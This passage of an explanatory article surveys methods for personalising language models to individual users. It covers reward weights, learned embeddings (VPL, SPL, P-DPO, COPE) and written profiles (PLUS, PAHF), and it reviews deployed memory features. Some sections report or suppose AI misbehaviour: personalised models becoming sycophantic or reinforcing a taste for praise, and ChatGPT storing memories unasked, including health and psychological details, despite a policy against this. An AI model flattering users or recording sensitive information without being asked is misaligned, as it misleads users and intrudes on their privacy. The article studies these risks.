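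Eldagla and colleagues tested whether personal weights help. They split each user's weights into a part shared by the whole population and a personal deviation, allowed both to be negative, and then set every deviation to zero. Accuracy should have dropped if personal tastes mattered to the predictions. They used 200 people from Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries, with a median of 225 comparisons each, far more than a chatbot user is likely to supply. Their full model was about three points more accurate than Skywork-Reward. Removing the personal deviations changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, well within the noise.

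In a test on 60 new users, fitting personal weights from five comparisons made predictions 1.2 points worse than giving everyone the population's weights, and it never improved them with up to 50 comparisons. Accuracy rises with more ratings in other experiments, perhaps because a method that starts without a good average needs a newcomer's first ratings just to match the accuracy that average would give.

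A null result like this could mean that the method is too weak to find personal tastes. To check, Eldagla and colleagues created 60 artificial users who often wanted opposite things. A single shared direction predicted 52% of these users' choices, and each user's own direction predicted 91%. They also planted an artificial preference in PRISM's data, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. So the method can find strong differences with the amount of data PRISM has. With one base function, LoRe did no better than chance on the artificial users, because its rule about weights kept it from representing people who dislike what others like, while signed weights reached 89%.

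People may still have personal tastes that are weak or that the embeddings don't capture. All of these numbers come from Skywork-Reward, a model trained to predict preferences in general, which may have kept little information about what people disagree on. The kind of answers being compared also matters, because PReF's volunteers chose between texts deliberately written in different styles, whereas someone comparing two chatbots' ordinary answers may mostly notice which one is better. But there is little evidence from real raters that a few ratings improve on a good average.

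### A user unlike anyone in the training set

A system with signed weights can handle an unusual combination of familiar tastes without much difficulty. It can represent someone who wants long, cold, humorous answers by giving some reward functions large weights and others negative weights, even if no training user had that combination.

A taste that the base functions don't measure is harder to capture. Suppose a system scores only detail and warmth, and a user cares only whether an answer cites its sources. Answers with citations tend to be more detailed, so the regression gives this user a large weight on detail. The user then receives more detailed answers, with or without citations. More ratings reduce the uncertainty in that weight but don't correct the mistake.

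Published results make it hard to tell how many people a system fails in this way. Cai and colleagues report that MRM's accuracy on the worst-served tenth of new PRISM users was 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. This could mean that the model gets those users' tastes backwards, but chance alone could also produce a similar figure. If the true accuracy were 65% for everybody, the unluckiest tenth would still score about 37% with ten test comparisons each, or 43% with fifteen.

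The base functions can also contain errors that the training users' comparisons don't reveal. Suppose two training users have weights of (1, 0.5) and (2, 1) on detail and warmth, so both care half as much about warmth as about detail. If the system overrates an answer's detail by 0.5 and underrates its warmth by 1, the errors cancel for the first user (1 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0) and also for the second, so neither user's comparisons can reveal them. For a newcomer with weights of 1.10 and −0.69, the errors add up to 1.24. The system would then predict a 78% chance that the newcomer chooses this answer over one they like equally well.

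*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) studies when a group of users is diverse enough to prevent such errors. In each round of its model, a system offers answers to a user from a fixed group, observes which one the user picks and updates all its estimates. Its regret is the reward users lose when the answer it ranks first is not their best one. The diversity condition requires the users' weights to cover every direction in which an error in the base functions could change some user's best answer. If the condition holds, a simple learner that always acts on its current best estimate keeps its total regret below a fixed limit, however long it runs. If it fails, even the best learner in a broad class has a worst-case regret that grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds.

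Going from a thousand rounds to a million only doubles the logarithm, so the average loss per round can still shrink towards zero. The proof also assumes that each user has one clearly best answer to every prompt. Kang gives a similar guarantee for learning from a fixed log of comparisons without stating diversity as an assumption, so it is hard to say how much the diversity condition adds to the others.

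The main theorems cover a fixed group of users, not the newcomer in the example, although the advice to recruit training users with varied tastes seems sound for both. The theorems also do not guarantee fast learning from a few ratings. In Kang's simulation, ten artificial users shared 400,000 rounds, or about 40,000 comparisons each.

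## A profile as an embedding learned by the model

Weighted sums suit tastes of the form "more of this, less of that". A preference for answers of about 200 words is harder to represent. A positive weight on length favours the longest answer and a negative weight the shortest, so the system would need another base function, for squared length, to favour a length in between. The alternative is to give the model a list of numbers for the user, called a user embedding, and let it learn how to combine those numbers with the text. One of them could then act as the ideal length. But the numbers have no labels, so nobody can tell what the user likes by looking at them.

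### Variational Preference Learning

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) started one line of this work. Its method, VPL, computes the embedding z from a few of the user's comparisons. A language model turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers. A small network, the encoder, combines these lists across all the comparisons and outputs a mean and a variance for every number in z. In the version built on Llama 2, z had 1,024 numbers. The means and variances define a probability distribution over embeddings, which stays wide when the comparisons reveal little about the user. The reward model takes a prompt x, an answer y and a z drawn from this distribution, and outputs the reward r(x, y, z).

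In training, the encoder receives some of one user's comparisons, D, and the reward model has to predict another choice by the same user, of answer y_w over answer y_l. Both networks learn from one objective:

$$\text{maximise}\quad \mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid D)}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w,z)-r(x,y_l,z)\big)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid D)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The part in square brackets is the log of the Bradley–Terry probability of the user's choice, averaged over draws of z from the encoder's distribution q. It rises towards zero as the predictions improve, so the encoder learns to store whatever helps predict the user's choices.

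The KL part penalises the encoder for the information it stores about a user. The prior, p(z), is the distribution for a user with no data, usually a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 for each number in z. The penalty is zero if the encoder outputs the prior for every user. Otherwise, each number with mean m and variance s² adds ½(m² + s² − 1 − ln s²) to the penalty. When β is 1, the objective is a lower bound on the log of the average probability of the user's choice over every possible z, which would take far too long to compute directly.

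The KL penalty also matters for the policy because it keeps the encoder's embeddings close to the prior. VPL trains one policy for all users by drawing z from the prior and rewarding answers that score well under r(x, y, z). For a real user, z comes from the encoder. If the encoder placed users far from the prior, the policy would receive embeddings unlike those it was trained on.

Poddar and colleagues also had to correct the size of the rewards. Comparisons show which answer a user prefers but only loosely indicate how large its reward should be, and the researchers found that different values of z produced rewards of vastly different sizes. Users with the largest rewards would then dominate the policy's training. The researchers therefore replaced each answer's reward with the average probability that the user would pick it over other answers in the data, which always lies between 0 and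 1.

"Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning" (VPL) tested the whole procedure on simulated robots, such as an arm that has to put a bowl where its user wants it. Choosing the most informative questions halved the number the robot needed to ask. With language models, the paper trained only the reward model, on simulated users. In the harder of two datasets, UltraFeedback-P, each user cares about a single quality of an answer, such as helpfulness or honesty, and supplies two to eight comparisons. With two types of user who disagreed on every pair, VPL predicted 75% of choices correctly, compared with 50% for a single model trained on all users' choices. With four types, VPL predicted 61% and the single model 53%.

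A pooled model trained on the honesty type alone reached 77%. If the other types are about as predictable, VPL achieved a third of the gain possible from knowing the user's type for certain. A lack of ratings probably explains only part of the shortfall. These simulated users make no mistakes, so two well-chosen comparisons could in principle separate the four types, and most users supplied more than two. But the pairs were drawn at random, and the encoder also had to infer which answer was more honest or more helpful.

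VPL was also robust to some inconsistency, and still outperformed the pooled model when the researchers reversed a quarter of a user's answers. However, they set β to zero for UltraFeedback-P, which removes the KL penalty from the objective. That is harmless when predicting choices, but nobody trained a policy on those embeddings, so the experiment doesn't show whether a policy could use them.

### How a model comes to ignore the user

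The KL penalty can be large enough that the objective is higher when the encoder stores nothing about users. Suppose half of a population prefers short answers, half prefers long ones, and everyone chooses their preferred length 90% of the time. Without information about a user's group, a reward model gives every choice a probability of 50%, for an average log-probability of −0.69. With that information, the average rises to −0.33, a gain of 0.37 after rounding. Suppose the encoder represents the group with one number, whose mean is 1.5 or −1.5 and whose standard deviation is 0.5. By the formula above, the penalty is 1.44 before it is multiplied by β. With β = 1, the penalty is almost four times the gain, so the objective is higher if the encoder gives every user the prior. With β = 0.1, the penalty is only 0.14, so storing the group raises the objective.

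When the model assigns every user the prior, z is noise and the system is effectively a pooled reward model. This failure is called posterior collapse, because the posterior (the distribution of z given the user's comparisons) collapses to the prior. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that VPL is prone to it on text. They mostly used β = 0.000003, at which even a KL of 1,000 would add only 0.003 to the loss, so an excessive KL penalty cannot be the main cause. On two-type data, VPL did not collapse at this β but did when they made it ten times smaller.

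In their explanation, the reward model can predict many choices from the prompt and both answers, without any knowledge of the user. The encoder's task is harder because it must work out what the chosen answers have in common from a few long, varied and ambiguous pairs. Early in training, its output, z, is close to noise, so the reward model reduces its errors fastest by giving z little influence. After that, changes to the encoder barely affect the predictions, and the encoder gets almost no training signal.

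Kim and Kim detect collapse by counting active units, the numbers in z whose mean varies noticeably between users. On four-type data, VPL had no active units at any of the three values of β they tried. The next table compares the accuracies they report for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with those Poddar and colleagues report for the much older GPT-2. SPL is Kim and Kim's method.

| UltraFeedback-P | Pooled, GPT-2 | VPL, GPT-2 | Pooled, Llama 3.1 | VPL, Llama 3.1 | SPL, Llama 3.1 |
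|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two types of user | 49.8% | 74.8% | 62.6% | 62.7% | 63.7% |
| Four types of user | 53.5% | 61.5% | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% |

VPL lost its 25-point lead on two types, but not because of collapse, since 91% of its units were active in that run. The embeddings differed from user to user but didn't improve the predictions. The data probably explain part of the change. A pooled model cannot get far above 50% if two equally common types disagree on every pair, so a pooled accuracy of 62.6% suggests that Kim and Kim's version contains many pairs on which the types agree, where knowing the user doesn't help.

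### Swap-guided Preference Learning

The remedy came from a simple experiment. Kim and Kim took a simulated user's comparisons and swapped the chosen and rejected answers in each, which creates an imaginary user with exactly opposite choices. In a run where VPL had worked, the swap reversed the sign of the means in z and left the variances alone. In a collapsed run it changed neither. Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL) turns this pattern into a training target by adding a loss:

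$$L_{\text{guide}} = \tfrac12\big(1+\cos(\mu,\mu_{\text{swap}})\big)+\eta\,\tfrac12\big(1-\cos(\ell,\ell_{\text{swap}})\big)$$

Here μ is the list of means, ℓ is the list of log-variances and η is a small weight. The cosine is 1 for two lists that point the same way and −1 for two that point in opposite directions. The first part reaches its maximum of 1 when the encoder collapses and gives both users the same means, and it is 0 when the two users' means are perfect mirror images.

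SPL also reshapes the distribution of z so that it can have several peaks. A normal distribution has only one, which is a poor fit when a user's comparisons could come from two quite different kinds of person. SPL passes z through two further steps, each of which rescales and shifts every number. The shift depends only on the part of the encoder's output that reverses under a swap, and the scaling only on the part that stays the same. SPL then uses z to scale and shift the numbers in the reward model's representation of the answer, whereas VPL just places z beside that representation.

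With four types of user, 96% of SPL's units were active and its accuracy was about five points higher than VPL's. The source of this gain depends on the model. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, SPL did almost as well without the guidance loss (62.1%), but with a 3-billion-parameter Llama, removing that loss lowered accuracy by three points. Training took 23.9 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 23.8 hours for VPL.

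Those gains rely on up to eight comparisons per user. When Kim and Kim gave the smaller model only two to four, SPL's lead over the pooled model shrank from 4.5 points to 1.2. Reversing a quarter of the choices lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points.

The mirror rule is also a strong assumption about people. Reversing all the choices of someone who wants 200-word answers produces someone who wants any length except 200 words. Such a person is unlikely to exist, but SPL still has to give them an embedding opposite to the real user's. This may work well for qualities that people want either more or less of, as the simulated types do, and less well for qualities that people want in a moderate amount. Like VPL's language tests, these experiments measured predicted choices and did not generate personalised answers.

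### A learned prefix for each user

*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes P-DPO, a method that learns a prefix for each user in the training data without using an encoder. The prefix is one or more vectors placed before the prompt, where word vectors would normally go, and it need not correspond to any real word. P-DPO trains the prefixes and the policy together using DPO.

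They build the prefix from components that users share, in one of two ways:

$$e_u = e_0 + o_u \qquad\text{or}\qquad e_u = w_{u,1}v_1+\dots+w_{u,K}v_K$$

On the left, each user's prefix is the generic prefix e₀ plus a personal offset o_u. On the right, each prefix is a weighted mixture of K common vectors, with K = 5 in the experiments. This mixture resembles reward factorisation, but it goes into the language model as input instead of adding up scores at the end, so its effect on the answer need not be a weighted sum.

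Every comparison trains a personal and a generic version of the model at once:

$$\text{maximise}\quad \alpha\,\log\sigma(\Delta_u)+(1-\alpha)\,\log\sigma(\Delta_0)$$

Δ_u is the gap between the implied rewards of the chosen and rejected answers with the user's own prefix, and Δ₀ is the same gap with the generic prefix. Only Δ_u counts when α = 1, and only Δ₀ counts when α = 0. In the population where 60% of users prefer short answers, the ideal generic gap is the pooled value of 0.32, while the personal gap is 2.20 in favour of the length each user prefers.

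An unseen user gets the generic prefix e₀, and therefore an unpersonalised model. For this reason, α should be below 1, so that the generic model is also trained to predict choices. Otherwise, the objective would allow any vector to be added to e₀ and subtracted from every user's offset, which would leave known users' prefixes unchanged but change the prefix an unseen user gets.

Li and colleagues tested this on the ten busiest workers in the Reddit TLDR data. With personal offsets and α = 0.5, the policy's implied rewards predicted 61.3% of these workers' choices, compared with 60.5% for ordinary DPO and 60.1% with α = 1. For workers outside the training data, who all shared the generic prefix, accuracy rose from 61.0% to 62.0%. The method helped these workers as much as those with their own prefixes, so most of the small gain probably did not come from learning individual preferences. It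 also took about 2,300 comparisons per worker, far more than a few ratings.

### Ratings placed in the prompt

A language model can also take a user's comparisons as part of its prompt. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to use them through few-shot preference optimisation. Each training step picks a user, puts some of that user's comparisons in the prompt and adjusts the model to favour the answer the user chose in another comparison. Over many users, the model learns to adapt to users who were not in the training data, without further training for each one. It forms its representation of the user internally each time it processes the prompt.

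One loss used for this sets a target for the gap between the two answers' implied rewards and penalises the squared distance from that target. The ordinary DPO loss always falls a little further as the gap widens, much as the logistic regression loss did for the user who picked the detailed answer all four times.

Singh and colleagues point out that N comparisons can distinguish up to 2^N kinds of user. This limit assumes that people always choose consistently. Ten ratings as noisy as those considered earlier could not reliably separate even three equally common kinds.

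The training users were synthetic and supplied more than a million comparisons. When a user's description was too vague to determine which answer that user would prefer, the researchers had another model refine the description until the preference was clear. The personalised model therefore learned from users with unusually coherent tastes. Its answers beat an unpersonalised model's 87% of the time for synthetic users and 70% for real ones.

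In one variant, the model first writes a description of the user based on the comparisons, then uses both the description and the comparisons to answer. Training favours descriptions closer in meaning to the true one, which is available because the users are synthetic. People can read a profile written this way, but a fluent description of a real person can still be wrong.

### Updating an embedding from occasional feedback

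The methods so far learn from comparisons collected in advance. Cao, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *COPE*, keep training as people use the assistant, when most replies get no feedback. Every user starts with a random prefix. When feedback does arrive, it consists of a written comment and a score, and each update then does three things:

- It adjusts the prefix, with the language model frozen, to make the user's comment more probable. This pushes the information in the comment into the prefix.
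- It trains the model to predict the user's score. On a ten-point scale, a prediction two points off earns a reward of 0.8 and an exact one earns 2.
- It trains the model to write better answers, using the user's score as the reward. If there was no feedback, the model's own predicted score takes its place. An answer that fails to complete the task, in the judgement of a separate model, earns zero.

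Cao and colleagues ran this with 256 simulated users, who each had 51 interactions across 17 domains before a test on new tasks in the same domains. The scores, out of 10, combine personalisation with task completion.

| Share of interactions with feedback | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 2.36 | 2.36 | 2.36 |
| Text profile, no training | 3.57 | 3.65 | 3.69 |
| Text profile, with training | 4.45 | 4.47 | 4.69 |
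| COPE | 4.58 | 4.69 | 4.74 |
| COPE plus retrieved past conversations | 5.08 | 5.23 | 5.36 |

Most of the improvement comes from training, and the embedding adds only 0.05 to 0.22 points over a trained model with a text profile. Retrieving past conversations adds another half point or more, so the prefix evidently loses some useful details.

Even the sparsest setting is generous, since a quarter of 51 interactions is about 13 written comments with scores. Google's developers rated only 0.6% of their coding assistant's messages. At that rate, the average user would have given 0.3 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and COPE would depend almost entirely on the model's own predictions of what users like. If the model overestimated how much someone enjoys praise, for example, training would reinforce the mistake until the user happened to object.

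### What each method demands

Shenfeld and colleagues needed about ten comparisons and a small regression to fit a newcomer's weights. The embedding methods compare as follows:

| Method | Feedback per user in the tests | Work for a new user | After a change of taste | Readable profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPL and SPL | 2–8 comparisons | One pass through the encoder | Recompute from recent comparisons | No |
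| P-DPO | About 2,300 comparisons | Training a prefix; generic answers until then | Train again | No |
| Few-shot preference optimisation | A few comparisons | None, but longer prompts | Replace old comparisons | Yes: the comparisons, and a description in one variant |
| COPE | About 13–38 comments with scores | Repeated training updates | Continues to update | No |

Of these methods, only VPL, SPL and few-shot preference optimisation can serve a new user after a handful of ratings without further training. Few-shot preference optimisation includes the ratings in the prompt for every request, and ten comparisons between 200-word answers add at least 4,000 words. VPL and SPL process the ratings once and store the result as a short list of numbers.

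Recomputing an embedding takes little compute, but the system needs a way to identify which ratings are out of date. VPL's encoder treats the comparisons as an unordered set. If a user gave eight ratings in favour of short answers and has since come to prefer long ones, the first few new ratings will look like noise unless somebody discards the old ones. COPE updates continually, and Cao and colleagues report that it stayed effective when simulated preferences shifted. This makes it the best suited to gradual change, provided that users keep commenting.

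Inspecting an embedding is harder. Poddar and colleagues plotted their embeddings and saw a cluster for each type of user, but they could recognise the clusters only because they had created the types. If a real user approved of a reply about the minimum wage, reading the 1,024 numbers in their embedding would not show whether the system had stored a taste for accuracy or for agreement. An auditor could instead give the reward model pairs of answers that reach opposite conclusions and see which score higher with that user's embedding. This would reveal a political lean on the topics tested, but the user could not do it alone, and could correct the profile only by giving more ratings. Poddar and colleagues warn that a personalised model could become sycophantic, and suggest that designers list topics on which it should not personalise.

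## A profile written in words

A text profile records in ordinary language what a system has learned about a user, such as "prefers short answers" or "is vegetarian". The user can read it, unlike an embedding, and object if it is wrong.

In most of these systems, a language model reads the user's ratings or conversations and writes a summary, which the system stores as a paragraph or a list of short notes. When the user sends a new message, the system looks for relevant notes and adds them to the model's context with the message. The model's weights do not change. In the earlier notation, the policy π(y|x) becomes π(y|x, z), where z is now text.

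A system can find relevant notes by comparing meanings instead of words. It turns the new message and each note into a list of numbers, then picks the notes whose lists are closest to the message's. The message "Any ideas for dinner?" can then bring up the note "is vegetarian", although they share no words.

### Training the model that writes the summary

An ordinary language model can write these summaries without training for the task, but the summaries often leave out the preference that matters. *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) uses Pets, a simulated dataset in which half the users prefer to read about dogs and half about cats. One summary by a model without this training said that the user liked short, factual information, but it didn't mention either animal.

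PLUS (Preference Learning Using Summarization) trains a summariser on whether its summaries help to predict the user's choices. The summariser reads the user's past conversations and writes a summary, z. A reward model then receives z, a new prompt and two answers, and predicts which answer the user chose. The summary's score is the log of the probability that the reward model gave to the actual choice, the same quantity that VPL's encoder is trained to raise. A vague summary that leaves the two answers with equal rewards scores ln 0.5, or −0.69. If the summary identifies the user as a cat lover, and the reward model therefore rates the chosen answer 2.20 higher than the other, it scores ln 0.9, or −0.11. Reinforcement learning makes the summariser more likely to write the second kind of summary. The reward model is then trained on the improved summaries, and training continues to alternate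 between the two models.

The next table shows the accuracy of a small reward model (half a billion parameters) when it is given different information about the user. In the last column, the model receives the simulated user's true preference or, for the real people in PRISM, their survey answers about what they value in a chatbot.

| Data | Pooled | VPL | Past comparisons in prompt | Untrained summaries | PLUS | Stated preference |
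|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, unfamiliar animals | 49.5% | 44.8% | 72.5% | 85.8% | 93.7% | 100% |
| UltraFeedback-P, two types | 58.1% | 58.4% | 59.6% | 59.9% | 69.4% | 69.1% |
| UltraFeedback-P, four types | 53.5% | 54.2% | 57.2% | 56.9% | 62.1% | 70.6% |
| PRISM, real people | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.1% | 61.3% | 62.9% | 62.6% |

In the first row, the models were trained on users who liked cats or dogs and tested on users who liked rabbits or birds. VPL's embedding did no better than chance on these new users, whereas a written profile can mention rabbits even if no training user cared about them. With two types of UltraFeedback user, PLUS did as well as a model that was given the user's type. With four types, it achieved about half the possible gain.

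The gain on real people is small. PLUS beat the pooled model by 3.1 points, but Distributional Preference Learning, which models how much people disagree without using information about who is choosing, reached 61.8%. The system also had access to earlier conversations from these people. Nam, Wan and colleagues report that PLUS and the other personalised reward models performed poorly on new users.

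They also gave the summaries to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which needed no retraining to use them. For 308 new PRISM users, a summary raised GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting the person's choice from 65.9% to 72.1%. GPT-4.1 scored 74.35% with or without one. Since the summaries helped only GPT-4o, the less accurate model, they may consist largely of general advice about good answers. The published examples are consistent with this, since all three mention detail and two ask for varied or balanced perspectives, which would suit many people.

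When GPT-4o had the summaries, its answers beat its default ones 72% of the time. However, the answers were judged by a reward model trained on the survey answers, and a model of that kind had predicted only 62.6% of people's real choices. Giving GPT-4o another user's summary would help show how much of the advantage comes from personalisation.

PLUS can also work without comparisons. When the summariser was given only past conversations, accuracy with two types of user fell by 1.1 points, to 68.3%. But those conversations contained only the answers the user had chosen, while ordinary chat logs contain both good and bad answers.

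### Asking first and correcting afterwards

PLUS learns from a fixed history, but preferences change. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes PAHF, a method developed at Meta that keeps revising the notes on a user. It is designed for agents, which are programs that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The agent asks the user when its notes don't make clear what to do, acts on the information it has, and updates the notes if the user objects.

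In the running example, Kate asks for her favourite drink. The agent has no note about drinks, so it asks her and records that she likes Coke. The next day the agent brings her a Coke, but she is sleepy and explains that she prefers tea when she is sleepy. On the third day she is sleepy again and the agent brings tea, but her taste has shifted to coffee, so she corrects it again. After each correction, a language model checks whether her remark contains anything worth keeping and, if so, condenses it into a note. The system merges the new note with an old one if the two are very similar, and otherwise adds it to the list.

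Asking cannot deal with a change of taste, because the agent asks only when it thinks it lacks information. An outdated note looks like an answer. Liang and colleagues prove that the expected number of mistakes over T requests is, up to a constant factor, at most

$$K+\gamma\,T\,m^{-k},$$

where K is the number of times the user's preferences change, γ is the share of requests that are ambiguous and k is the number of questions the agent asks about each of those. Each question has m possible answers and cuts the remaining uncertainty by a factor of m. Take 1,000 requests, of which 20% are ambiguous, and three changes of taste. Ignoring the constant, one four-way question per ambiguous request gives 3 + 200/4 = 53 mistakes, and two questions give about 16. Without corrections, mistakes after a change keep growing in proportion to the number of requests.

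The proof assumes that the user objects to the first mistake after every change and that one correction repairs the memory. Someone who objects to one mistake in ten would see about ten mistakes per change on average, and Google's developers rated far fewer than one message in ten.

Liang and colleagues tested PAHF on simulated users. Forty of them asked a household robot to fetch or put away objects, and twenty shopped with an agent that had to pick one of three products or none. The agents first learned each user's tastes with feedback and then took a test without it. The researchers then changed the users' tastes and repeated both stages. The table shows the share of test tasks the agents got right.

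| | Household, original tastes | Household, changed tastes | Shopping, original tastes | Shopping, changed tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both (PAHF) | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

After people's tastes changed in the household tasks, the agent that only asked questions did worse than an agent with no memory. It had recorded the old tastes as certain, so it stopped asking. This didn't happen in the shopping tasks, where the questions-only agent improved.

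Adding questions to corrections raised the test scores by 0.5 to 3.4 points. Questions helped more during the learning stage, where they prevented many early mistakes. These results probably overstate how well corrections work, since the simulated shoppers always pointed out exactly which feature of a product was wrong.

### What deployed assistants remember

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have some form of memory (Dash, Wu and colleagues, *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, 2026). According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. The page does not list thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, though users can sometimes mark a remembered source as relevant or not relevant.

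OpenAI introduced saved memories in April 2024. ChatGPT wrote these notes during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as a request to remember a trip. The notes became outdated. In an example from OpenAI's *Dreaming*, published in June 2026, a user who has returned to California asks for takeaway suggestions and gets places in Singapore. Thurrott, a technology news site, quotes a statement that saved memories could also contradict one another.

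The newer system, which OpenAI calls dreaming, works in the background. It reads across many conversations and rewrites what it has stored, so a note that someone is going to Singapore in July becomes, in August, a note that they went. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's own test results:

| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
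|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts about the user | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following the user's preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying correct as time passes | 52.2% | 75.1% |

The new system still fails more than a quarter of OpenAI's own tests on preferences. OpenAI describes tests in which the model has to use a remembered fact or preference where it is relevant. A model could do well on those and still bring up the same preference where it isn't relevant.

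Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings feed into general training. OpenAI says it may train on the entire conversation around a rating, even if the user has opted out of training. For personal accounts that have not opted out, it may also train on ordinary chats and remembered information. Anthropic, which makes Claude, stores the whole conversation for up to five years after a rating and may use it for training. It first removes the link to the user's ID, and it does not combine the feedback with the user's other conversations. Rating a Claude response may therefore influence a future model for everybody, but it should not shape the user's own profile.

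In these documents, neither company describes training a reward model for each user. OpenAI describes the routine of text and retrieval from the start of this section. Gemini's memory isn't evidence of a personal reward model either, since a system can store notes about people without training anything on their ratings.

OpenAI does not explain on its help page how ChatGPT decides which information is relevant. It also warns that the memory summary users can read may omit details, and that the sources shown under an answer may not include every factor that shaped it. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could therefore influence a user's profile indirectly, but assuming that they do would be speculation. A user who wants ChatGPT to remember a preference is better off stating it in words.

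### What ChatGPT wrote about 80 people

Dash and colleagues examined the older saved memories. They recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who requested copies of their data under the EU's data protection law and donated them for research. The data contained 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the 80 users.

ChatGPT created 96% of the entries without being asked. The researchers identified requests by searching the message before each entry for phrases such as "remember" or "add to memory". The phrases they list are in English, but 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages, so the search may have missed some requests. Even if it missed four for every one it found, ChatGPT would still have created about 80% of the entries unasked.

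They also report that 52% of the entries contained psychological information. Most of this is less intrusive than it sounds, because nearly three quarters of those entries recorded desires, a category that covers everyday preferences and goals. But others recorded loneliness or a fear of failure in career decisions, and 35% of participants had health information in their memories. OpenAI's stated policy was that ChatGPT should not store such sensitive information unless the user asked.

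The most reassuring figure, that 84% of memories are grounded in what the user said, is actually the average share of a memory's words that also appear in the user's history. That history includes earlier memories, which ChatGPT wrote. The overlap is 63% when memories are compared with only the user's own messages in the same conversation. Shared words also don't guarantee a shared meaning, since "I can't stand jazz" and "User likes jazz" have their most important word in common.

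In a better check, GPT-4o judged whether each entry followed from the conversations and stored memories. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. The last two groups come to about 185 entries, or nearly three for each person with any memories. Some of these may be correct, because GPT-4o couldn't see files that users had uploaded. Others clearly over-interpret what the user said. When one participant asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT stored that the user likes Nirvana. That may well be true, but the participant could also have been making a playlist for somebody else.

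### A question asked for someone else

Suppose a mother types "How can I stop being scared of speaking in class?" on behalf of her ten-year-old son, and the system stores "User is anxious about speaking in front of others." This is a good entry by the standards of the ChatGPT study, because it paraphrases the message closely and nothing in the conversation contradicts it.

Three months later, she asks for help with a job interview. The system retrieves the old note because interviews and speaking in class are close in meaning, and half of the model's answer is about breathing exercises and coping with nerves. She has no reason to connect this with her son's question. She may conclude that the chatbot gives mediocre interview advice, or even that she sounded nervous. An agent built like PAHF wouldn't ask whether she gets nervous, since its memory appears to contain the answer, and it would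 detect the mistake only if she objected.

The note also threw away information that could have exposed the error. Say that 70% of people who send such a message are asking for themselves. The next week she asks for help with a ten-year-old's spelling list, a request ten times as likely from someone who was asking for a child. The chance that she was asking for herself then falls to

$$\frac{0.7\times 1}{0.7\times 1+0.3\times 10}\approx 19\%.$$

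A system could make this revision if it had kept the original message, including the doubt expressed in it. If it had kept only the sentence, it would have two separate notes, one about her anxiety and one about her child's spelling. Dreaming may do better because it goes back to the conversations, although OpenAI's published examples concern facts that expire rather than facts attributed to the wrong person.

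### Words compared with numbers

| | Weights | Embedding | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the user read it? | Only if the base functions have clear labels | No | Yes |
| How can the user correct it? | Change a weight or give more ratings | Give more ratings | Rewrite or delete a sentence |
| Can it express "tea when sleepy"? | Only if a base function captures it | Possibly, but nobody can check | Yes |
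| Can another model use it? | Only with the same base functions | Not without training | Yes |
| Characteristic mistake | Credits a known feature for a taste the system doesn't measure | Ignores the user | Stores a guess as a fact |

A text profile is flexible because the model interprets it afresh each time, but the model can also misinterpret it. In one example from PLUS, GPT-4 used a summary of the user to personalise an answer about the appeal of cats. According to the summary, the user valued "personalization, autonomy, and balanced perspectives", and GPT-4 linked the autonomy of cats to the user's "appreciation for independence". Personalisation and balance are qualities people want from a chatbot, so the summary was probably describing what the user liked in answers, but GPT-4 treated it as a personality trait.

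The thumbs-up on the minimum-wage answer is even easier to over-interpret. From that one rating, a summariser might write "values accurate summaries of research" or "supports a higher minimum wage". A regression with a penalty would spread the credit over several features and keep every weight small, while each of these sentences commits the system fully to one explanation. A more careful summariser would write that the user approved of a friendly, accurate reply which concluded that a moderate rise in the minimum wage destroys few jobs. This note takes up more of the context, but it avoids guessing why the user approved.

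Correcting a text profile can take more than one edit. In ChatGPT, deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory saved from it, and telling ChatGPT not to mention something leaves the original source in place. To remove the note about her anxiety completely, the mother would have to delete the memory, the chat about her son, and anything else that contains the information. If she deleted only the note, a system that rereads old chats could write the same note again.

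## Whether real users prefer models fitted to them

Researchers usually test personalised models on simulated users or check only how well the models predict people's choices. The people who supplied the ratings rarely try the resulting models. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited the participants of PRISM back about two years after they had rated chatbots' answers. Of the original 1,500 people, 530 returned, from 52 countries. Each compared a model fitted to their own ratings with three others.

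### Four models side by side

In 2023, PRISM's participants wrote a few sentences about how an AI should behave and then talked to chatbots. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". They continued with the model they had rated highest and rated two more answers at every turn. They gave about 46 ratings each on average, well above the ten or twenty that many methods are designed to use.

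Kirk and colleagues built their models on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model, and gave every returning participant four versions:

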